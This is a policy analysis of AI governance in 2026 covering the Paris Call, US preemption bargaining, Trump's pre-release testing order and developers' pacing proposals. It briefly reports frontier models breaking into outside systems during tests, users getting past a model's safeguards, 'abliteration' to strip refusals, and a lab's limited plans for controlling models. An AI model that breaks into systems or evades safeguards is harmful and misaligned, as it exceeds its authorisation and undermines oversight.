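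The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signers of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They were six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four research and civil-society groups, including SaferAI. A day later, the list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and dropped the Japanese company Sakana AI.

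The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although Bessent attended, and neither did China. Google, Meta and xAI had signed in Seoul but did not sign in Paris, and no Chinese companies signed. A developer that slowed down because of the Paris Call would have had no assurance that most of its strongest rivals would slow down too.

The signers made three groups of promises:

- They would build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, so that people could compare them.
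- Developers would disclose what their models can do and the known risks, support independent evaluation, and install mechanisms to shut models down.
- Governments and companies would warn each other about serious incidents, and governments would give whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns.

The promise about shutdown mechanisms does the most to address the pace of AI development. It covers models in training and internal use as well as released ones, and the text gives pauses as an example. Earlier pledges mostly dealt with release, but an AI system can cause harm inside a company long before then. However, the signers did not agree on when developers should use these mechanisms, so a company could build one and never have to use it. The Seoul pledge did require companies to stop at a threshold, but it let each company set its own.

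Other promises were heavily qualified. Developers would support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with their existing practices. A company that allows little outside testing could therefore keep that promise without allowing more. Developers of frontier models acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but did not promise to prevent it. The signers also agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

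The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and the text supports the complaint. It contains no deadline, no common limit on risk and no penalty, and it names nobody to check whether the signers comply. It is weaker in this last respect than the Seoul commitments, under which a missing document was at least easy to spot. Mistral, which also signed in Paris, had still not published its Seoul framework when Stelling and colleagues counted.

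Governments had asked for more on their own in September 2026, when the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Paris signers cited that call as groundwork but did not repeat the demand for mandatory testing. They did promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so how much the promise requires depends on how demanding each country's standards are. The wording may have been softened to get companies to sign alongside governments.

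King Charles III had more success with Google. He invited the parties to Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. Two months after the invitation, in early December, Google, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" of AI, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Neither the king nor the foundation sells AI models, so both were closer to the usual idea of a neutral third party than a company head would be.

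## The proposed trade of federal safety rules for an end to state laws

The Golden Gate Institute for AI, another convener that sells no AI models, runs an annual conference in Berkeley, California, called The Curve. According to *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026), it draws a few hundred AI researchers, laboratory executives, safety activists, funders, politicians and journalists. Much of it takes place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. An executive can therefore suggest a concession there without committing the company to it.

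In 2025 the guests included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. Many of the guests had fought each other the year before over SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, recounts in *A Coalition For The Future* that many backroom conversations were about a "grand bargain". Safety advocates would get federal rules for frontier models, and accelerationists would get preemption, meaning federal law would override a wider set of state AI laws. Leicht supported the deal and met few people there who would have refused it if the choice had been theirs.

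### What each side would give up

Federal frontier AI rules would bind a handful of companies, while state AI laws also deal with children's chatbots, hiring software and faked images. Some of the laws safety advocates would give up therefore matter most to parents, workers and consumers, who had not agreed to the trade.

Safety advocates would also give up working through state legislatures, where they had been winning. California, New York and Illinois had all passed frontier safety laws by July 2026, while Congress had passed none. A federal law that stopped states from adding to their laws would leave advocates dependent on Congress to respond to any new danger.

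Accelerationists would have to accept federal regulation that many of them think unnecessary. In return, they would deal with one set of rules instead of what the office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, calls a "patchwork" of state regulation. Their objection to state laws is fair, because a developer cannot sensibly train a different model for each state, so the strictest large state can end up setting policy for people who never voted for it. But the argument is weaker for the frontier safety laws, which mainly burden the largest developers, who can afford to comply with three similar laws.

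### Why each side feared being cheated

Leicht describes guests who wondered whether the other camp really wanted a deal, and whether they might do better by tricking it. In the following weeks, the public call to prohibit superintelligence made safety advocates look uninterested in compromise, and angry posts about Anthropic and California's SB 53 did the same for accelerationists.

Safety advocates had good reason to be cautious about the timing of the trade. Preemption can start on the day a president signs a bill, but federal rules need officials, funding and months of drafting, and a later administration can neglect them. Suppose safety advocates value the state laws, including the freedom to pass more, at 4 and working federal rules at 10, and think there is a 30% chance that the federal rules will ever work as promised. If preemption starts at once, the trade is worth 3 to them on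 average, less than the state laws alone, so they refuse it. If preemption starts only once the federal rules are working, they keep the state laws if the rules never work, which raises the trade's average value to 5.8.

The delay would also give accelerationists a reason to help write the federal rules. Suppose they value ending the state laws at 6 and the federal rules at −3. With immediate preemption, they get 6 if the rules never work and 3 if they do, so they do best if the rules never work. With delayed preemption, they get nothing until the rules work and 3 afterwards.

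Accelerationists, too, feared that they would get less than they bargained for. Every serious proposal lets states keep some powers, such as enforcing general consumer law or regulating how people use AI, and a determined state could use these to bring back much of what Congress had overridden. Preemption might also expire after a few years while the federal rules stayed in force, and accelerationists could then face both federal and state regulation.

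A mediator could have proposed terms to address these fears, but would have needed someone on each side with the authority to accept them. The Curve's attendees in Berkeley could not speak for Republican leaders, the White House or the investors who wanted state laws gone. They also could not speak for state legislators or children's groups. Leicht warned that the attendees might split into the factions of coming political fights.

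### The money on each side

Some of those factions had election funds. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports a single national framework for AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. That September, Meta started a separate super PAC with tens of millions of dollars to support state candidates friendly to AI. Meta was therefore already spending money to influence this dispute a year before Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the White House accord.

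On the other side, former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up Public First, a network that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave the network's advocacy arm $20 million in February 2026, about a fifth of what Leading the Future had started with. The group opposes preemption unless Congress passes stronger safeguards than the states have, which leaves room for a bargain, but only on demanding terms.

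Leicht had urged both camps to think carefully before using their PACs against people who shared most of their views about technology. Campaign money makes compromise riskier for the legislators who would have to write it. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, faced this risk in June 2026, when she was about to publish a bill with Obernolte. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that Carson also leads, ran advertisements in her home state of Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI legislation.

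### From a ban on state laws to bills that spare them

The first attempt at preemption offered no federal safety rules in exchange. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot override a state law by itself.

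In March, the White House (2026) again asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, in its National Policy Framework for AI. It wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard" and no new federal rulemaking body. States could still protect children, punish fraud and decide where data centres go, but they could not regulate AI development or penalise developers for crimes other people committed with their models. This was close to what safety advocates feared from the bargain, that state laws would go and little would replace them.

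Obernolte and Trahan came closer to a real trade. The draft of their Great American AI Act, released on June 4, would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, it would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These laws included a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data. The sponsors said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", although the text did not distinguish this from preemption.

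OpenAI had proposed something similar two days earlier. Its blueprint called for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). This would make the trade smaller and easier to trust, because safety advocates would know roughly which rules they were getting, but they could no longer get states to improve on those rules.

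The June draft had one good answer to the fear that Washington would neglect its own rules. It would have let state attorneys general enforce them too, so that the federal government would not be a "single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). But the attorneys general could have enforced only what the federal rules required, so they could not have made up for weak rules.

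Industry, civil-society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Carson told Roll Call that it would turn the floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

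Obernolte and Trahan came closest to mediating in this case, spending seven weeks collecting objections and rewriting the text. In July they introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes a much narrower preemption clause. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, but they could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's target, but the clause prohibits only "new" obligations, so it is unclear how much of the existing laws would survive.

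The narrower clause won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group, whose support the sponsors welcomed in a statement on Capitol Releases. ARI was unconvinced. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that preemption would start immediately, while the private market for checking companies' safety work would take years to develop. The sponsors had also removed the clause's end date, so the new version did little to reassure anyone who worried that the federal safety rules would never arrive.

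The bill's definition of adequate safety was another problem. Licensed outside verifiers would judge whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. ARI objected that the developer would make this calculation first, when deciding whether to release the model, and would have a strong incentive to conclude that the benefits were greater. The government could step in only if the risk was imminent.

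By September, safety groups were openly rejecting the trade. On September 16, ARI (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders in which twenty organisations and five individuals, including Bores, asked for binding standards set by government and for states to keep the right to go further. They wrote that Congress should not give up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". Public Knowledge signed both documents, which suggests that it would tolerate narrow preemption if it had to but preferred none.

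### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

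Two differences from the FRONTIER Act help to explain the reaction. Under that bill, the government would license outside verifiers and could withdraw a licence from one that was too friendly to its clients, whereas Anthropic's evaluators would have needed no licence. The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model before justifying the decision at a hearing, with provisional orders lasting up to 45 days. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would have had to persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block anything. Judges would protect developers from a careless or vindictive official, which is a legitimate aim, but a model might do its damage before they ruled.

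Anthropic looked well placed to broker a deal because safety advocates trusted it more than most frontier developers, and it had paid for campaigns against weak preemption. In Kydd's 2003 model, a message is credible when it comes from someone who shares the listener's interests, so Anthropic might have been able to persuade safety advocates to accept a compromise. But it would have to obey the law it was drafting, and the draft was softer on developers than a bill that two members of Congress had already introduced. Secrecy probably weakened its credibility further, since safety advocates learned of the terms from a leak, after the company had begun showing them to legislators. Amodei asked for more in his November legislative outline than the leaked bill contained.

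### Three bills and no trade

By December 4, three serious frontier AI bills were before Congress, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with the earlier proposals.

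| Proposal | Federal safety rules on offer | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | None | Most AI laws unenforceable for ten years |
| White House framework, March 2026 | No new regulator | Laws on AI development and other "undue burdens" overridden |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Published frameworks, incident reports, outside verification | Laws on model development overridden for three years |
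| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties, plus emergency orders against imminent risks | No new state duties on frontier transparency, audits or incident reports, with no end date |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Unlicensed evaluators, with blocking only through a court | Some laws overridden, wording to be revised |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Outside verification and a blocking power, but no binding federal standards | Stronger state laws survive |
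| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Approval required before each release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Government standards and evaluators inside companies | Stronger state laws survive |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, and is the only proposal in the table that directly regulates the pace of development. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the Commerce Department's testing centre require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research.

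Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, a long time at the current rate of AI progress, although the power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. But the delay would not create the gap in protection that ARI complained about in July, because the bill leaves state laws in force.

Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Its only Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, likes it partly because it leaves her state room to set its own safeguards. Some conservatives oppose preemption because they want states to govern themselves, so offering it does not guarantee Republican votes.

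Preempting state AI laws may be necessary to win enough Republican votes for federal safety rules. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat in line to lead the committee that handles AI, published a legislative framework that did not discuss preemption. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, replied that there would be "no compromise" unless she took preemption of state frontier AI laws seriously. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, but they need some Republican support to pass a bill, and Trump could veto it.

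The bargain had failed by December. The 2025 ban would have given accelerationists only their half of the trade, and the December bills would give safety advocates only theirs. The proposals that offered something to both sides lost support from one or the other. Trahan's experience shows how little authority the people proposing them had. Democratic leaders resented that she had bypassed them, many in her party considered the July bill unacceptable because it would preempt state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, which dropped preemption.

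Both camps also had reasons to wait. Leicht had argued in 2025 that they should settle before AI became an ordinary partisan fight. Safety advocates who held out seem to have been right that they could get better terms, since the OpenAI break-in and the elections brought them much stronger bills without their giving up state laws. Accelerationists could count on a sympathetic president and a slow Congress. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Still, waiting is an odd strategy for anyone who thinks a catastrophe could come within a year or two, because a mediocre federal law in 2025 might have done more to reduce that risk than an excellent bill that was still a draft in December 2026.

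### New Orleans without the companies

The Future of Life Institute deliberately excluded the industry from a meeting it held in New Orleans on January 26–28, 2026. About 90 people came, and they reportedly did not know who else would be there until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which retells a report by The Verge. The institute had invited technology executives to a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, and its organisers thought corporate influence had dominated such discussions.

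The guests came from the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation, from unions and churches, and from groups founded by bereaved parents. The text that followed, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), repeats the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. It also demands off-switches, safety tests for chatbots before release, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Its supporters range from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

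Leaving out the companies made this text possible, because a developer's chief executive would probably not have signed a document that could send chief executives to prison. The meeting also brought together people who could later act as a bloc. At least eleven of the twenty organisations behind the September letter to the Senate, counting sister groups, had sent someone to New Orleans. Some of them had opposed preemption well before the meeting, but it may have helped to widen the opposition.

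The drawback was that nobody in the room could slow anything down. The declaration commits no developer to any action and contains nothing to attract accelerationists. The declaration also made the grand bargain harder to revive. A coalition that includes parents' groups and unions cannot easily give up state laws on children or employment in exchange for rules on frontier models, because some of its members joined because of those laws.

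The Curve kept inviting the companies, and in October 2026 its guests were more worried than before. Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that several speakers said developers might have to limit how intelligent future systems become. If strict enough, these limits could amount to a ban on superhuman AI. An employee of one major laboratory told Pariser that the companies had plans for controlling their models for the next 14 months, but that nobody had a reasonable plan after that.

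People who work inside the laboratories could offer this kind of candour, which was lost in New Orleans because they were excluded. Confidentiality probably encouraged the candour but also reduced its value. Newton could not say who had called for a cap, so the public could not tell whether a chief executive or a junior researcher had done so, and no company had to explain why it was still training larger models. The speakers gave few details of how a cap would work, and Newton adds that enforcing one would require powers that no laboratory or single country has.

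Jacobs and her fellow Democrat Don Beyer openly described their bill at the same conference. It included a federal standard-setting agency and an "emergency switch" for shutting down models. Both said they disliked the FRONTIER Act's preemption. Two months later they published the draft of the SAFE AI Act, so anyone could compare it with what they had said in Berkeley.

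## The 2026 executive order on testing models before release

A president can set up a voluntary testing program without Congress. On May 21, 2026, President Trump was hours away from signing an executive order that invited developers to let federal agencies test their most powerful models before release. He canceled the ceremony after David Sacks phoned to object, then signed a lightly edited version twelve days later.

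The order was a response to Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. Until then, the administration had mostly left developers alone, but Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, now suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves new medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, as Kahn recounts in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). More than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, asked him in an open letter to have the government test and approve powerful models.

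### Ninety days, if a company agreed

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* contains the full May draft, which was much milder than either proposal. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency would develop a classified test of how well a model could hack. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". A developer could ask whether its new model was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before passing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would together choose those partners, who would use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

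Developers could choose whether to take part, and the section did not, under one of its clauses, authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Much of this was already happening. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models before release. The draft order would have added the security agencies, which have classified information and hacking expertise that the Commerce Department's staff may lack.

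Anthropic and OpenAI supported the voluntary scheme, but technology companies pushed for a review period of 14 days instead of 90. Several AI executives said their companies might not be ready to share models so early, according to WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*.

### Who called the president

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing. It cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their flights, as the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

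Sacks's part in this is well supported. He had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but still attended briefings on the order. Earlier that week he had told the officials drafting the order that he could accept it, though he wanted a shorter review. He then went directly to Trump without telling them.

The evidence about Musk and Zuckerberg is weaker. *Silicon override*, a Washington Post report reprinted in the Mumbai Mirror, cites three unnamed people who said that both men had warned Trump about the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) puts their conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, before the cancellation. Musk called the claim false, writing that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign and that he still did not know what the order contained. Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only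 afterwards, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

The Post's own timeline partly supports the denials. *Silicon override* (2026) places the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had announced the postponement that morning. But it also reports that it was only after those calls that Trump told his staff the order could not move forward. Sacks may therefore have stopped the signing, and Musk and Zuckerberg may have confirmed Trump's decision. Trump may not have needed much persuading, since one source told Axios that he "just hates regulation".

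### Would a voluntary review have become compulsory?

According to the Post, Sacks and the technology leaders mainly argued that companies would end up needing the government's permission to release a model, whatever the order called it. This is plausible because once an official test for dangerous models exists, a company that skips it looks reckless, and the officials it has rebuffed may also buy its products or control its exports.

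Sacks also warned that reviews would delay small updates, help China catch up and give a later administration something to abuse. Officials replied that 90 days was a maximum, that minor updates would not have to wait, and that the order would not bind future presidents. They were right about updates. Their point about future presidents was less convincing, because a later president would inherit a working test and companies used to taking it, and could more easily make the review mandatory.

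A developer could also lose most of its lead if it used the full 90-day review period while its rival skipped the review, like the lone pacer in the pace-or-race example. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that participating companies would release their models later, but thought the security justified the delay. They described the order as about the mildest step the government could take, and warned that without it officials would improvise after the first serious attack and probably overreach.

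Others who wanted the order expected it to return. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute told Kahn that Mythos was the first of many models to pose such a threat, so pressure on the government would keep growing. The day after the cancellation, his institute published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. The institute is an advocacy group, so its poll deserves some caution, but Bannon's letter also showed that Trump's supporters were divided.

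### What the June order changed

Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not put off a framework forever as models grew more powerful. Sacks joined the decisive meeting on June 1 by phone. Trump concluded that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day review, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, and he signed the order the next day without a ceremony.

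The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differs from the draft in only two notable ways.

| | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Length of government review | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who designs the test | Treasury, NSA and the cybersecurity agency, consulting the head of the federal standards institute and others | The same agencies, with the commerce secretary added to those they consult |
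| Who decides which models are covered | The NSA's director | The NSA's director |
| Who examines a covered model | "The Federal Government", with no agency named | The same |
| What happens if a company declines | No penalty | No penalty |

In both versions, the review comes before a developer shares the model with trusted partners, so the public might wait longer than 30 or 90 days.

People close to the talks credited Sacks not only with the shorter review but also with securing a voluntary framework and pushing for the ban on compulsory licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). But the May draft already had both the framework and the ban, in almost identical words, so if he won them, he did so before the phone call. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a lobbyist and former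 counsel to Vice President JD Vance, says that Sacks perhaps won a battle but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

Reactions to the signed order differed widely. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the policy analyst Adam Thierer dismissed the order's "voluntarism" as a fiction that would give officials more ways to control AI.

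### Review without the framework

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the framework, but the administration was already intervening in releases before they finished. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after reports that users had got past their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both offline entirely for more than two weeks, according to ChinaTechNews' *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Later that month the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 government-approved partners. About two weeks later, on July 9, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 more widely.

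Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Google said on July 21 it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cybersecurity model. She mentions no delay to the model's release.

Government review therefore delayed access to models from two developers before the voluntary framework existed. Anthropic was responding to a binding export order, and OpenAI to informal pressure. One senior AI executive called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime" in The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), and a trade association asked for a formal process instead. Companies feared that the government would retaliate with export controls if they pressed too hard.

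Sacks had been right that a government could turn review into licensing, but stopping the May order did not prevent that, since officials used powers they already had. Signing the order in May would probably not have spared Anthropic and OpenAI either, because the draft would also have allowed 60 days, until July 20, to design the framework.

### A framework for companies' eyes only

The White House said it had completed the framework by the August 1 deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On August 4, officials went through the framework with those three companies, as well as Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller ones. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, which made the need for outside checks easier to see than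 in May.

The officials told the companies that they would test only closed models, whose developers control access. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption the next day in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption suited Nvidia and Meta, which had campaigned against early restrictions on open models. It is hard to justify on security grounds, because a review before release is the last chance to catch a problem in an open model.

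The White House decided not to publish the framework. The order required secrecy for the hacking test and the threshold for covered models, but not for the framework. An official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Some secrecy makes sense, since a published test could show attackers what to look for or help developers train for it, but those risks don't explain hiding the timetable, the confidentiality rules or what happens when a reviewer finds a serious danger. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

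Secrecy also made it hard to tell how voluntary the scheme was. *热点问答丨白宫为何召集美国人工智能企业开会* (吴, 2026) lists whether a company would suffer for refusing among the unanswered questions. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that a company could refuse once the White House considered its model a security risk, and the events of June support her view. She called the scheme a "soft compliance system", according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026).

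In early September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework's text. They argued that secrecy helped the largest developers because the White House had largely left smaller and open-source companies out of its briefings (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The submissions described above all came before August 1. Outsiders can't know whether a later model went through the finished framework unless its developer or an official tells them.

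### What a phone call is worth

Company heads continued to speak directly with the president. In the week of August 17, Zuckerberg and Trump discussed by phone a proposed industry-funded national AI regulator that would test models before wide release. A senior official said Zuckerberg opposed it. Another person said Trump had placed the call and Zuckerberg asked only for appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach. Both accounts appear in The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*. That title overstates the pattern, since the May review was voluntary from the start and the August call did not end the regulator proposal.

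A company's access to officials can also hurt its competitors. The export order against Anthropic followed a warning to Bessent from the chief executive of Amazon, which develops its own AI models. The warning may have been sincere, but Anthropic could not know what other companies were telling officials about it.

This kind of access gives a would-be mediator leverage. Someone who can persuade the president to drop a policy can change what each side expects to happen without a deal. Safety advocates might accept modest terms from such a person because he could end the government scheme they would prefer with one phone call. They would also want his support for any deal, since he would then be less likely to undermine it. But he has less reason to offer them much, because he can do well without an agreement.

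Sacks's leverage had limits. His call delayed the order by twelve days and probably helped to cut the review by 60 days, but the rest of the scheme survived because other people with access to Trump, including AI executives, wanted it. Sacks was also pushing Trump in a direction he already favoured. Persuading Trump to accept a binding limit would be a harder test of anyone's influence.

Officials and safety advocates will also remember that Sacks told the drafters he could live with the order, then used his access to go over their heads. That hurts a negotiator's reputation more than open opposition, because the other side can no longer rely on his agreement. Zuckerberg's part in May is disputed, so it would be unfair to judge him by it, but he has since published his views. In an August essay quoted by The Next Web, he argued that holding back a model for as little as one month would put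 America's lead over China at significantly greater risk. The June order allowed the government up to 30 days. Safety advocates had reason to recall the essay in September, when Zuckerberg reportedly drafted an accord for them to judge.

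## The developers' attempt to agree on a slowdown in 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The charter uses AGI to mean AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but the promise would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

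A promise like this could ease the pace-or-race problem near the finish, because a leader risks less by slowing down if its closest pursuer has stopped competing with it. But OpenAI kept the right to judge how close a competitor was and whether that competitor cared enough about safety, so OpenAI could avoid the obligation indefinitely by doubting either. The charter also bound only OpenAI, so a leader with several pursuers would still have had to worry about the others.

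Euronews (2026) compared the charter with the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 and found that the principles did not mention stepping aside. In 2018 OpenAI had wanted fewer developers competing in the final stages of AGI development, but Altman now wanted to spread the technology widely. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share it so broadly that nobody held the ring. Leaving the promise to step aside out of the new principles does not formally withdraw it, but a competitor would be unwise to count on it.

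### What the employees asked for in July

In June 2026 Anthropic argued for a joint pause that the participants could verify. Amodei was also losing patience with governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that AI had struggled to program at all four years earlier and now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

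In July, Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body to test models before release. The testing would affect the pace of development only indirectly, for example if a developer had to spend time fixing a model that failed.

After the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt to new capabilities, according to Axios.

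On July 28, employees of the frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but it did not ask for a slowdown to begin.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the signer list saved on the first day. The list then had 1,134 signers, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 signed anonymously.

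| Employer | Signers on July 28 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

Almost half of the signers worked at Anthropic, although it is much smaller than Google or Meta. Some others worked at newer companies such as Thinking Machines and Inherent Laboratories, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). At most 18 could have worked at xAI, and only if it employed everyone in the last row. Willison reported that the total had reached 1,324 by August 2.

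The statement's signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, who direct the research that a slowdown would restrain. Their seniority made the statement hard to dismiss as a protest by junior staff.

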